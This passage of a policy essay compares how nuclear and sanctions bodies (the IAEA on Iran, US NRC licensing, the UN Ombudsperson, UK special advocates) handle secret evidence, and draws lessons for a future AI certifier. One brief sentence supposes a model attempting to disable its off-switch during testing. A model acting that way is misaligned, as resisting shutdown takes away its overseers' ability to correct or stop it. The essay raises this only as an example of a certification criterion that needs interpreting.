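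Amano replied that the story misrepresented the agency's work, and that the same duty of confidentiality covered "hundreds" of arrangements with other countries (Amano, in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*). This was a good answer to the charge that Iran had received unusual secrecy, but it did not help anyone judge whether the inspection would be adequate. Iran could presumably have agreed to publication, since the confidentiality was largely for its own protection.

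The agency released the most useful details only after it had the samples. Amano confirmed in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* that Iranians had swiped the surfaces themselves. His deputy, Tero Varjoranta, then said, according to the Associated Press' *UN agency*, that the agency had taken precautions by approving the sampling points, watching through video and still cameras, and tracking the process by GPS. He added that the agency had let a country's own people take samples on more than 40 earlier occasions.

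The White House said this disproved the critics' warnings, while three Republican congressmen expressed "grave concern" that Iran could "self-inspect". Both sides overstated their case, because Iranians had done the part of the inspection that gave them the best opportunity to cheat, but had not run the inspection alone.

Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director general of the agency, made a better objection. He knew of no other case in which a country suspected of trying to make nuclear weapons had taken its own samples for the investigation. The 40 earlier cases rebut this objection only if at least one involved a country under similar suspicion, and Varjoranta did not say that any did. It is also unclear whether inspectors were in the building. Diplomats cited in *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site* (Murphy and Nasralla, 2015) said the arrangement provided for experts to be present,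 but an Iranian spokesman said they were not. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* also describes inspectors directing the work without being there.

The leak therefore helped the public discover a real weakness, but it also encouraged an exaggerated account that the agency could not fully correct without breaking its own rules. Iran does not seem to have needed to keep precautions such as cameras and GPS tracking secret. If the agency had published its list of precautions in July, the argument could have started with Heinonen's question.

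The public at least knew that an arrangement existed, which made it a fairly shallow secret in Pozen's terms for state secrets. Ten days after signing the road-map, Salehi said there was no separate agreement for the Parchin visit (Press TV), but Amano had already publicly mentioned a separate arrangement on Parchin.

### Public criteria and a private change to them

The JCPOA was public, so anyone could read what Iran had to do before sanctions relief. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that Iran had met each requirement. Iran had filled the openings in the core vessel of its Arak reactor with concrete and stopped enriching uranium at its Fordow plant. It had no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed at its main enrichment plant, no more than 130 tonnes of heavy water, and no more than 300 kg of uranium enriched up to 3.67%.

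For most quantities, the agency confirmed that Iran was within the limit without giving the measurement, so a reader could not tell whether Iran had 299 kg of enriched uranium or 50 kg. Still, the public knew the standard and knew that the agency had staked its reputation on a definite answer. Publishing the criteria and withholding the evidence seems a tolerable compromise, provided that the published criteria are the ones the certifier applies.

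The Joint Commission, which represented Iran, the six powers and the European Union, oversaw the deal and kept its decisions confidential. In September 2016, Albright and Stricker (2016) reported in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* that the Commission had secretly exempted some of Iran's nuclear material and equipment from the deal's limits before sanctions relief began. They relied on unnamed officials, and Reuters, which covered their report in *'US, others agreed secret exemptions for Iran'* (2016), could not verify it.

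The Commission's own documents later confirmed much of the report. The IAEA's *Communication dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016) circulated eight of them, eleven months after the sanctions ended. Iran had more than 100 kg of waste containing low-enriched uranium when it made the deal. The documents classed the uranium in the remaining waste as "unrecoverable", so it did not count towards the 300 kg limit, according to RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016).

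Suppose, using invented figures, that Iran had 290 kg of enriched uranium in ordinary storage and another 30 kg in waste. The published limit covered uranium in "different chemical forms", so a reader who had seen every measurement but didn't know the private rule would count all 320 kg and conclude that Iran had failed. The private rule excluded the waste, so the total was 290 kg and Iran passed.

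The deal limited hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling highly radioactive material, to six cubic metres because larger ones could help Iran separate plutonium. Two days before sanctions relief, the Joint Commission (2016) let Iran keep operating 19 larger cells, the biggest of which measured 3.40 × 2.74 × 5.0 metres, or about 47 cubic metres. The deal's public text allowed such exceptions with the Commission's approval, but the public did not know that the Commission had approved these. On the same day, the Commission approved a plan for Iran to send its excess heavy water abroad. Albright and Stricker objected that Iran still controlled large amounts of it in storage in Oman.

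The exemptions may have made little practical difference. The Wisconsin Project's *The real problem with Iran's nuclear exemptions is secrecy* argues that they appeared minor, partly because Iran could not feed uranium into a centrifuge without first recovering it from the waste. Albright and Stricker had already argued that recovery is usually straightforward and that a country racing to build a bomb might think it worth the effort. The office of the Commission's coordinator called the documents mere "clarifications" (Press TV), but the Washington Institute counted four of the eight as concessions that went beyond the deal.

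Whichever description is right, there was little reason to hide the decisions. Disclosing that uranium in waste would not count does not reveal a weapon design or expose an informant. The secrecy also left legislators unsure what they should have been told. The US State Department said it had briefed Congress fully, but Senator Bob Menendez, a senior member of the Foreign Relations Committee, said nobody had briefed him on the exemptions.

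An AI certifier would have to interpret its criteria too. If the law required a model never to disable its off-switch, the certifier might decide that attempts to do so in an unrealistic test did not count. It could be right, but it should publish the interpretation before announcing that the model had passed.

### How the closure has held up

In April 2018 Israel revealed that its agents had taken a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The archive supported the IAEA's main finding of a coordinated weapons programme before the end of 2003 and contained far more detail than the agency had obtained by asking Iran. The United States left the JCPOA the following month and reimposed its own sanctions.

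Over the next few years inspectors found traces of uranium at three undeclared sites in Iran: Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Varamin, Marivan and another site, Lavisan-Shian, had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. In June its Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. European governments then triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect that September.

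The 2015 assessment was therefore right about the programme but too reassuring about nuclear material. The agency had found "no credible indications" that Iran had diverted such material in connection with weapons work, and had judged that any amount available to the programme would have been too small to distinguish from measurement error. The statements were carefully worded, but a reader could easily have taken them to mean that no undeclared material was involved.

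Missing evidence probably explains most of that mistake. Publishing the agency's files in 2015 would not have revealed what was in the Tehran warehouse or restored the building at Parchin. Marivan is less clear. The 2015 assessment named it as the site of a large explosives experiment, yet inspectors did not take samples there until 2020, after Iran had refused them access for months. Outside experts who could read the whole file might have pressed for an earlier visit. But the site's name was already public, so secrecy was at most part of the problem. The road-map's short timetable probably mattered too.

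Secrecy was a much more direct cause of the confusion over the Parchin samples and the exemptions. In both cases officials had the relevant information and could have released it without much risk.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Closes Iran’s Nuclear Past, Not its Future* (2015) noted that when the Board closed the old inquiry, it also told the agency to pursue any future concerns. The agency later opened a new inquiry, but by 2026 it was struggling to account for Iran's uranium, 440 kg of which was missing. A certifier that closes an inquiry should publish a list of the checks it could not make, so that the next inspectors know where to begin.

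## Proprietary and classified evidence in US nuclear licensing

People who doubted the IAEA's conclusions about Iran had no right to read the evidence or question the inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, gives some objectors a chance to do both.

Anyone whose interests a licence may affect can ask the NRC for a hearing. They must submit at least one acceptable "contention", a specific objection that the hearing could settle. A three-person licensing board hears the dispute first. The losing side can ask the commissioners who run the NRC (the Commission) to review the result, and can then go to a federal appeals court.

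The NRC has separate rules for proprietary papers, details of a site's physical security, and classified information. The rules get stricter in that order, and objectors become much less likely to see the evidence.

### Proprietary papers

Suppose a company wants approval for a new reactor fuel. It submits a test report showing how hot the fuel can get before its metal casing fails. The NRC needs the temperatures to judge whether the fuel is safe, but the company spent years obtaining them and doesn't want to give them to its rivals. (The company is invented, but the procedure is real.)

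The procedure is in the NRC's regulations at 10 CFR 2.390, published in full in *Rules of General Applicability* on eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. The company has to ask for secrecy when it submits the report. It marks each page that contains secret material, gives a reason such as "trade secret", and puts that material in a separate document as far as possible. Companies usually file two versions, a complete one for the NRC and a public one with the secret passages removed.

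The company must also attach an affidavit, a statement signed under penalty of perjury, from a senior manager it has put in charge of reviewing the material. The affidavit must show where each passage the company wants to keep secret is and describe the specific harm that publication would cause.

The NRC then checks whether the material is confidential. It considers whether the company has kept the material secret, whether companies normally keep such things secret and have a sensible reason to, whether the company sent it in confidence, and whether it is already public. If the temperatures pass this test, the NRC must still decide whether to publish them, by weighing the public's right to know the basis for the licence against the harm to the company's competitive position.

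If the NRC refuses to keep the report secret, it explains why and sets a date for publication. The company might then want the report back, but the NRC will not return it if it is part of the basis for an official decision. If the NRC keeps the report secret, the company's opponents in a hearing may still be able to read it under a protective order, which forbids them to pass it on. The board can also hold a closed session about the report. If the NRC later decides to make the information public, it releases the transcript of that session too.

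An AI certifier could copy most of this procedure. The affidavit makes a named person responsible for each claim of secrecy, and under the balancing test, proving that something is a trade secret does not guarantee that a company can withhold it.

The procedure encourages companies to mark too much as proprietary. The NRC has no duty to check unmarked documents for secrets and may publish them, so a cautious lawyer will mark anything doubtful. The NRC can also waive the affidavit, and the balancing test achieves little if officials nearly always side with the company. A certifier could discourage overmarking by publishing how many secrecy requests each company made and how many the certifier refused.

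### Safeguards Information

Safeguards Information is a US legal category for unclassified but protected details about the physical security of nuclear sites. It is different from IAEA safeguards. It includes a site's security plan, the design of its protection system, and weaknesses the operator has not yet fixed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008) explains that people must handle it more like classified information than ordinary business secrets.

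A reader must have a "need to know" and pass a background check. A person has a need to know if their work or their case requires this particular information. The background check normally involves fingerprints, a search for criminal records, and a judgement about whether the person is trustworthy. A guard at one plant might pass the check but have no need to read another plant's security plan. Anyone who mishandles the information can be fined, and a wilful violation is a felony.

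The NRC exempts some people from the background check, including members of Congress who request the information for oversight, officials who plan for emergencies, and certain foreign representatives. It concluded that the checks would interfere with oversight and could strain its relations with foreign regulators. An AI law should similarly exempt legislators. Senator Menendez's complaint that nobody had told him about the Iran exemptions shows how easily legislators can be left uninformed, and a slow background check would be another excuse for not informing them.

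Objectors may also need protected information just to write a contention specific enough for the board to accept, so the NRC can let them apply for access before they join the case. Mondaq's *SUNSI You Later* (2021) explains that this covers both Safeguards Information and other unpublished documents, and that decisions to grant or refuse access can be reviewed. An AI certifier would need similar rules, because otherwise it could reject an objection as too vague when the missing details were in its own files.

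These arrangements may change. A proposed rewrite of the NRC's security rules covers access and information handling, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules*.

### Classified evidence, step by step

Subpart I of 10 CFR Part 2, which dates from 1976, governs classified evidence in licensing hearings. It applies to Restricted Data (a legal category that covers nuclear weapon design and the production of weapons material) and to other information classified for national security. The steps below follow the July 2026 text in eCFR's *Special Procedures Applicable to Adjudicatory Proceedings Involving Restricted Data and/or National Security*.

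In a hypothetical case, a company wants to build a plant that would enrich uranium in machines of a classified design. A local group argues that the machines could leak uranium hexafluoride, a gas that forms a toxic acid in damp air. The company has concluded from a classified analysis that a serious leak is very unlikely.

The company must first try to make its case without the classified analysis. All parties have a duty to avoid classified evidence where practicable, even if everyone present has a clearance.

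If the company cannot avoid using classified evidence, it files an unclassified notice. As far as classification allows, the notice gives the subject of the evidence, its highest level of classification, when the company expects to use it and why it matters to the dispute. The group might learn, for example, that the company will rely on a secret analysis of how valves fail, and would then know what to ask about.

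The group can now apply for security clearances for itself, its lawyer and any experts it needs. It has to name them and explain why each one needs access. It can also apply for classified information that the company has not used, which is important because that information might include an unfavourable analysis. The board can hear other issues in the meantime, or suspend the case for up to 100 days. It can suspend the case for longer only if all parties consent or it finds that the extra delay would not be contrary to the public interest.

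Even then, the Commission grants access only if it decides that doing so would not be "inimical to the common defense and security". If the information came from another government agency, that agency can veto access in writing. If the board refuses access, the group can appeal to the Commission. If the board grants access and NRC staff appeal, the group has to wait for the result.

The company must give every party an unclassified statement that describes the classified evidence as accurately and completely as possible, regardless of who gets a clearance. The group can suggest changes. If the board decides that the statement covers everything relevant, it uses the statement and keeps the classified evidence out of the record. If not, the board must explain why the statement falls short. I think this would be the most useful step in Subpart I for an AI certifier, because an opponent can argue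 about the public summary before the decision. Iran's critics had no such opportunity with the Parchin arrangement.

The board can admit the classified analysis only if its relevance is clearly established and leaving it out would harm a party or the public interest. After hearing all the evidence, the board removes any classified material that isn't needed in the record.

Section 2.912, the rule on weight, applies when the group never gets access. Suppose the analysis puts the chance of a serious leak at one in a million per year, and the assumptions behind it have not been checked by any critic of the company. The board and the Commission must take into account "any lack of opportunity to rebut or impeach the evidence", but they decide how much this matters, so they could treat the figure as little better than a guess or accept it in full.

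A stricter AI law could prohibit a certifier from lifting a ban if the argument for lifting it fails without the unchallenged evidence. That might block every approval that depended on hazardous research, so a more workable rule would require at least one independent critic to have read any secret evidence that decides the case. Subpart I does not provide for this, and it has no equivalent of the independent officials who, in some other systems, test secret cases on behalf of an absent party.

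These protections can be avoided because they cover only the evidence used in a hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for nuclear exports make a similar limit explicit. Its *Special Procedures for Classified Information in Hearings* do not apply to classified information that the Commission and the rest of the executive branch exchange outside the hearing, though officials must declassify as much of it as is feasible and reflect it in their public statements as far as classification allows. An AI certifier could likewise avoid its own hearing rules by reading the decisive intelligence in a private briefing. The law should therefore cover everything the certifier relies on, inside or outside a hearing.

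### Diablo Canyon and the secret attack scenarios

Diablo Canyon is a nuclear power plant on the California coast. In December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, applied to store used fuel there in up to 140 steel and concrete casks. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local nonprofit, objected that the NRC had not considered what a terrorist attack on the casks would do to the environment. The Sierra Club and a local citizen joined the objection.

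The group relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions and to tell the public that they have done so. The Commission replied that NEPA did not require it to consider terrorism. It argued that an attack was too remote a consequence of granting a licence, that nobody could calculate the risk, that NEPA did not require a worst-case analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place for sensitive security issues.

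The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this position in June 2006. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Sidney Thomas (2006) wrote that the NRC had failed to comply with NEPA, although the court dismissed the group's claims under two other laws. The court accepted that security might justify a different procedure, but not that it excused the agency from its duty under NEPA altogether. It also noted that the NRC could still receive information from the public even if the public could not see its analysis.

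The court relied on *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a 1981 Supreme Court case about a facility the Navy had built in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store any there. The Supreme Court held that the Navy did not have to publish an environmental statement about storing them, but that if it was planning to do so, it still had to consider the environmental effects privately. The law can therefore require an agency to assess something without requiring it to publish the assessment.

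An AI certifier should likewise have to write down its full reasoning, even if nobody outside may read it. Such a duty is hard to enforce. In *Weinberger* the Supreme Court concluded that the Navy's compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny", so no judge could find out whether the Navy had done the work. When an agency does required work in secret, someone with access needs to be able to check that it was done.

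After losing in court in 2006, the NRC had its staff produce a new assessment of Diablo Canyon that considered ground attacks and attacks using a large aircraft. The staff concluded that even in the most severe plausible case, the nearest resident would probably receive a radiation dose well below 5 rem, the normal annual limit for US radiation workers. They published that figure and some general reasons for it, including the strength of the casks and their low profile, which would make them hard to hit with an airliner. They withheld the specific attack scenarios and the amount of radioactive material they assumed would escape.

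Mothers for Peace asked for a closed hearing where it could see the withheld material under a protective order. The Commission refused, arguing that the law allowed it to withhold the information, that it had a duty to protect national security, and that a meaningful hearing would require it to disclose too much. It also believed that the risk of sharing the information, even under such an order, outweighed any benefit.

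The Commission did order its staff to list the documents they relied on and the legal reason for withholding each one. It let the group dispute those reasons and appointed an officer to review them and check that the list was complete. The group therefore knew what kinds of evidence existed, which is more than the public knew about the Iran exemptions.

In February 2011 the same three judges ruled for the NRC in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. In his second opinion, Thomas (2011) found that neither NEPA nor the Atomic Energy Act requires a closed hearing, and that the Commission had acted within its discretion. The group had not disputed the legal reasons for withholding the documents, so the court assumed those reasons were valid.

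The Commission reasonably worried that a detailed attack scenario could help an attacker. But its argument that a hearing would require disclosure is weak, because the group asked for disclosure only in a closed session, and Subpart I exists to protect secrets in hearings. The Commission was also deciding whether outsiders could check its own staff's work, which gave it a reason to underestimate the benefit of a hearing.

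The most important disagreement was over which attacks the staff had left out. The staff used an "Ease" indicator to estimate an attack's difficulty from the time, complexity and technology involved. Mothers for Peace argued that the staff had wrongly used it to exclude reasonably foreseeable attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff considered ten scenarios and dismissed three as too difficult. If one of those three would expose the nearest resident to 50 rem, the published figure of less than 5 rem would be badly misleading, even though it was accurate for the other seven.

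An AI certifier that dismissed some attacks on a model as unrealistic could reduce this risk by inviting critics to submit their own attacks and publishing how many it tested and how many it dismissed, with a general reason for each dismissal. Critics could contribute without seeing any secret material.

Other courts have disagreed about whether agencies must assess the risk of a terrorist attack. In 2009 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, held that the NRC did not have to consider an attack by air when it renewed the licence of the Oyster Creek plant, according to Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009). The Ninth Circuit has kept its view and applied it outside nuclear power. The Ninth Circuit (2012) accepted the Department of Energy's assessment of a terrorist attack on a high-containment biology laboratory in California, and its *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016) applied the 2006 ruling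 to the redevelopment of a Navy site in San Diego. The agencies won both cases, so the duty seems fairly easy to satisfy once an agency accepts that it exists.

### A laser enrichment plant with a secret process

GE-Hitachi's laser enrichment plant used classified technology, unlike Diablo Canyon, where the casks were ordinary technology and the attack scenarios were secret.

GE-Hitachi Global Laser Enrichment applied in 2009 to build a plant near Wilmington, North Carolina. The plant would use SILEX, a process in which lasers help separate uranium-235, the form of uranium needed for reactor fuel and some nuclear weapons. The Australian company Silex Systems had developed the process privately, but the US government classified its details in 2001. Governments could also classify the details of a privately developed AI training method.

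NRC staff with security clearances reviewed the classified parts of the application. The public could read an edited version of the application, an environmental impact statement and the staff's safety evaluation. These documents gave the plant's location, planned capacity, maximum enrichment of 8% and likely effects on air and water, along with the staff's conclusion that the plant met the NRC's requirements. They did not explain how the separation equipment worked. A resident could therefore check much of the environmental analysis but had to trust the staff on anything that depended on the design.

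The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) notes that enrichment plants get a more formal hearing than most nuclear projects. The law requires a hearing for these plants even if nobody objects. Nobody formally opposed the licence for the Wilmington enrichment plant, so the licensing board itself had to question the company and the NRC's staff. The NRC issued the licence in September 2012.

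A compulsory hearing is a sensible safeguard when the technology is secret, because outsiders may not know enough to object. The board members were independent of the staff and had technical expertise. But they had no opponent to suggest awkward questions or bring a competing analysis, so the absence of objections is only weak evidence that the classified material was strong.

The licensing process did not require applicants to assess whether a new enrichment plant would help nuclear weapons to spread. In 2010 the American Physical Society petitioned the NRC to require this assessment. A commercial success could encourage other countries to try laser enrichment, even if no classified detail leaked. The NRC rejected the petition in 2013, after it had issued the licence, because it considered its existing rules sufficient.

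The physicists did not need classified information to raise this concern, and having it would not have made the NRC answer them. An AI law could leave a similar gap. If a certifier announced that one company had built a safe general autonomous system, rivals would learn that such a system was possible and might try to copy it less carefully. The conditions for lifting a ban should specify whether the certifier must consider that risk.

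The company never built the Wilmington plant. In October 2026 the NRC's final environmental review supported a licence for another laser enrichment plant, in Paducah, Kentucky, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Silex expects the final licence in early 2027.

### Who could object to an AI approval

The hardest part of the NRC's system to transfer to AI would be security clearances for objectors. Clearances take time, and a 100-day suspension is already awkward in nuclear licensing. Under new rules for hearings announced from 3 December 2026, the more complex cases should take about 11 to 13.5 months, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The full 100 days would use up about a quarter to a third of that time. The rules also reduce how many documents the NRC's staff and other participants must disclose,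 so objectors may have less time and less material.

An AI certifier could usually wait for experts to be cleared. The greater danger is that the company would change its model in the meantime, and the experts would then be reading about an old version. The certifier could require the company to freeze the version under review. It could also clear a pool of experts in advance, including known critics of the industry, so that they could start work as soon as a company applied.

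Nationality is a harder problem. The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, which would exclude many of the world's leading AI researchers. This may not matter much in a local dispute about a fuel store, but agreement among cleared Americans would not be the broad scientific consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence requires.

The NRC's exemption for certain foreign representatives suggests a partial solution, which is to protect some information without classifying it so that foreign experts can read it under other safeguards. A certifier should use the least restrictive category that prevents the harm and, where possible, classify a single paragraph instead of a whole report. Foreign experts would still be unable to read the most sensitive findings, so the certifier should say which of its conclusions depended on those findings.

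Clearances also let the government control who may object. This is a particular problem if the government wants the ban lifted, perhaps because its armed forces want to use the system. Officials could reject an effective critic on security grounds without having to explain why in public. Even officials acting in good faith would probably find it easier to approve a former official than a campaigner who had spent years attacking them.

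A separate panel could hear appeals from people refused access, and the certifier could publish the number of refusals. The panel would still depend on the security services for information about each applicant, so it could not remove their influence entirely. An organisation whose chosen expert was refused should at least be able to nominate another, so a refusal would not end its objection.

An AI law would also have to define who counts as an interested party. People who live near a nuclear plant have an obvious interest in its licence, but almost anyone could claim to be affected by general autonomous AI. The certifier could not give thousands of objectors access to secret evidence. It could accept written objections from everyone and, to avoid choosing its own opponents, let a few organisations with different views choose the experts who would read the evidence.

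## Removing names from the UN sanctions list on classified evidence

Objectors in a US nuclear licensing case can apply for a security clearance, but someone the United Nations has accused of supporting al-Qaida has almost no chance of getting one. Instead, a UN official called the Ombudsperson reads the secret evidence, interviews the accused person and recommends whether the sanctions should end.

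A committee of the UN Security Council's 15 member states keeps the list of people and groups linked to al-Qaida or Islamic State. Every country must freeze their assets, stop them from travelling and keep weapons from them. Governments propose the names, often based on intelligence. The sanctions began in 1999, and in 2012 a special rapporteur told the United Nations that they had become a permanent tool of counter-terrorism.

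### How the Kadi rulings changed the UN's procedure

In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets. He did not see the evidence, and at the time only a government could ask the committee to remove a name.

Kadi sued in the EU courts. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU had breached his rights to defend himself and to have a court review his case. The court annulled the EU regulation that applied the UN's decision to him, but did not rule on the decision itself. It gave the EU three months to correct the problem. European governments now had a legal duty to the UN to freeze assets that their own courts might order them to release.

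The Security Council created the Ombudsperson in December 2009. At first the office could only gather information and set out the arguments, and any committee member could block a removal. In September 2010 a lower EU court ruled for Kadi again and found that the new office was no substitute for judicial review. In June 2011 the Council let the Ombudsperson recommend removals and made those recommendations difficult to reject. The committee removed Kadi from the list through this process in October 2012.

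The last Kadi ruling, in July 2013, dealt with secret evidence. EU judges may read material that the accused person cannot see, but at least one of the reasons for the sanctions must have enough factual support. If the authorities refuse to show the court their evidence, the judges must decide without it. Kadi won because the authorities had not backed up their allegations against him.

### A petition from start to finish

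Lionel Dumont, a French citizen, came off the list on 21 February 2025. Richard Malanjum, then the Ombudsperson, gives the dates of each stage of his case in a report to the Security Council (Malanjum (2025), in *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025*).

A petitioner starts by explaining to the Ombudsperson why they should not be on the list. Someone whose earlier petition failed must add new information. The Ombudsperson then asks committee members and other relevant states for what they know, with documents where possible. Those states usually include the one that proposed the listing and the ones where the petitioner lives and holds citizenship. In Dumont's case, Malanjum sent the petition to the committee on 28 December 2023 and spent six months gathering information.

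The next stage is a dialogue with the petitioner. In Dumont's case, it ended when Malanjum submitted his report on 28 October 2024. The Ombudsperson tries to interview each petitioner in person to judge their credibility and state of mind. In one recent case this was too dangerous, so Malanjum spoke to a relative and a lawyer instead.

By the time of the interview, the Ombudsperson has usually read any secret evidence that states agreed to share. In a hypothetical case, a state claims that a petitioner met a bomb-maker in Istanbul in May 2019 but forbids the Ombudsperson to reveal the claim. The Ombudsperson can still ask the petitioner about all their travel that year and request an old passport. The petitioner may then resolve the allegation without learning what it was.

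The confidential report covers the evidence and the arguments, and recommends whether to keep the name on the list. The test, set by Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, is whether there is enough information today to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. A person who helped al-Qaida can therefore come off the list after breaking with it.

### When a recommendation takes effect

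If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, it normally stays. In two recent cases, the committee confirmed the listing on the day Malanjum presented his report.

If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. If they disagree, any member can have the question referred to the Security Council, and the sanctions continue until the Council decides. Malanjum presented his report on Dumont on 23 December 2024, and Dumont came off the list 60 days later.

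Before 2011, a single state on the sanctions committee could keep someone on the list by objecting. Now it has to persuade the other 14 members or take the dispute to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. When the UN Office of the Ombudsperson described the procedure in 2024, the committee had never overturned one of its recommendations. The recommendations may have been sound, or successive Ombudspersons may have avoided recommending removals that a powerful state would fight. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the Ombudsperson's reports are confidential.

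By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions and completed 105 of them. The committee had granted 72, removing 67 people and 28 groups or other entities from the list, and refused 33. It had also removed four people before their reviews were finished. At least one more removal through the Ombudsperson followed in June 2025, according to a UN notice.

The 33 refusals make the 72 removals more believable, but the 69% success rate can't be used to estimate how much of the whole list is mistaken, because people with strong cases are more likely to petition. Malanjum also worried that many people on the list did not know they could petition.

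### What the public learns about a removal

The public notice of Dumont's removal, the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025), gives his date of birth and a long list of aliases. It says the committee considered his petition and the Ombudsperson's report, but does not explain why the committee removed him. Dumont received a redacted copy of the report four weeks later.

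In September 2024 one country suggested publishing the reports on people who had been removed from the list. Malanjum replied that greater openness should not make states less willing to share information in future cases. That concern is a good reason to withhold intelligence, but the committee could still publish its reasons in a sentence or two, for example that it had no credible evidence of contact with al-Qaida after a certain year.

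The committee can also remove a name without using the Ombudsperson's procedure. On 27 February 2026 it removed the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), whose former leader had become Syria's president. Massoud (2026) reported in *UN Security Council removes Jabhat Al Nusra and HTS from sanctions list* that the United States had pushed for the removal and China had at first objected. An analyst quoted in the article thought China wanted leverage over Syria's policy on Uighur militants.

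The UN notice for HTS does not mention an Ombudsperson's report. It reprints the old list entry, including the claim that the group "remains aligned with Al-Qaida", and does not explain what had changed. There may have been good diplomatic reasons to remove HTS, but a reader cannot tell whether the committee stopped believing the accusation or decided it no longer mattered. If an AI law lets a government lift a ban for political reasons, it should at least require the government to say so rather than present the decision as a finding that the technology is safe.

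### When a state will not share its evidence

States share classified evidence with the Ombudsperson voluntarily. According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson, Austria signed the first access agreement in July 2011. By March 2025 the office had 22 agreements or arrangements and one special arrangement, though the UN has 193 member states. Some states without an agreement share material case by case. The Security Council encourages states to sign agreements, but it also requires the Ombudsperson to obey any confidentiality rules set by the state that supplies the information.

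The Ombudsperson cannot force a state to share information. In the three cases that finished in the six months to March 2025, one state never replied to Malanjum's requests, so he completed his work without its help. An allegation without evidence can hardly provide a "reasonable and credible basis" for sanctions, so a state that refuses to share its evidence usually weakens its own case.

A committee member's refusal to share intelligence with the Ombudsperson can still harm the petitioner. The member could show the intelligence privately to other members to persuade them to keep the sanctions, and the case would then be decided on evidence that no independent reviewer had seen.

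At the UN, the secrets usually belong to states that want the restriction kept, but in most AI cases they would belong to the company that wants it lifted. Under the same principle, if a company refused to show a certifier its test results, the certifier should give the company no credit for them and leave the ban in place. Intelligence about dangerous AI work abroad would be harder to deal with, because the government holding it might want the restriction kept or lifted.

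The Ombudsperson's access also depends on money. Some states will discuss sensitive information only in person, and in one case the UN could not pay for Malanjum's trip. He had to cancel meetings with officials and interviews with the petitioner and a character witness. The committee allowed two more months, and he eventually travelled. His consultant's contract depended on budget approval, and in March 2025 he gave notice that he would resign that October. An AI certifier's independent reviewer should have a fixed term and secure funding, so that nobody can weaken a review by cutting its budget.

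### British special advocates

The Ombudsperson is neutral, so nobody who reads the secret evidence represents the petitioner. Of the 112 petitioners, 64 had a lawyer, but a petitioner's lawyer does not normally see the classified material either. British courts provide someone to argue for a person who cannot see the secret evidence.

Tomkins, in *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom*, describes several ways British civil courts handle sensitive evidence. Under public interest immunity, a judge can let the government withhold a document, but then neither side can rely on it. In a closed material procedure, the government can use the document in court without showing it to the other side. The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended this procedure to ordinary civil claims, such as those alleging that British officials were complicit in torture.

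A special advocate is a security-cleared barrister who represents the excluded person's interests in the closed part of the case. They can argue that the government should disclose more, and can challenge the evidence that stays secret. But the advocate is not the person's own lawyer and has no professional responsibility to them.

A special advocate can talk freely to the person until the advocate reads the secret evidence. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the person, and the government can object. The person can still write to the advocate, but does not know what would be useful to write about.

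In the Istanbul example, a special advocate would learn about the alleged meeting only after losing the chance to ask the person about it freely. The person might have been at a wedding in Leeds that weekend, with 100 witnesses, and never think to mention it. The advocate could argue that the informant was unreliable or that the dates did not fit, but could not offer the alibi. The Ombudsperson has an advantage here because they interview the person after seeing the secret evidence. A special advocate's advantage is a duty to look for weaknesses in the government's case.

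### The duty to disclose the gist

A special advocate can do little for an excluded person who does not know what the accusation is. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered control orders against three men. These orders let the government impose curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects without convicting them of a crime. Much of the case against the men was secret.

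The judges followed a ruling that the European Court of Human Rights had made earlier that year and held that a suspect must be told enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. What the suspect is told is often called the gist. The government can keep its sources and detailed evidence secret if the gist meets that standard. But the hearing is unfair if the suspect receives only general assertions and the case depends mainly on secret evidence, however strong that evidence seems.

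In the invented example, "you have supported terrorism abroad" would be too vague to answer, while "you met a bomb-maker in Istanbul in May 2019" would let the suspect mention the wedding. But if only one other person knew about the meeting, disclosing it could expose an informant. The government may have to choose between disclosing the allegation and giving up the restriction. The Home Secretary eventually revoked AF's control order rather than disclose more.

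The duty does not apply to every secret hearing. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance was not entitled to the same disclosure in his discrimination claim. His liberty was not at stake, and the judges gave more weight to national security. Companies and campaigners in an AI case would probably have a weaker claim than AF had, so an AI law should state the duty instead of leaving it to the courts.

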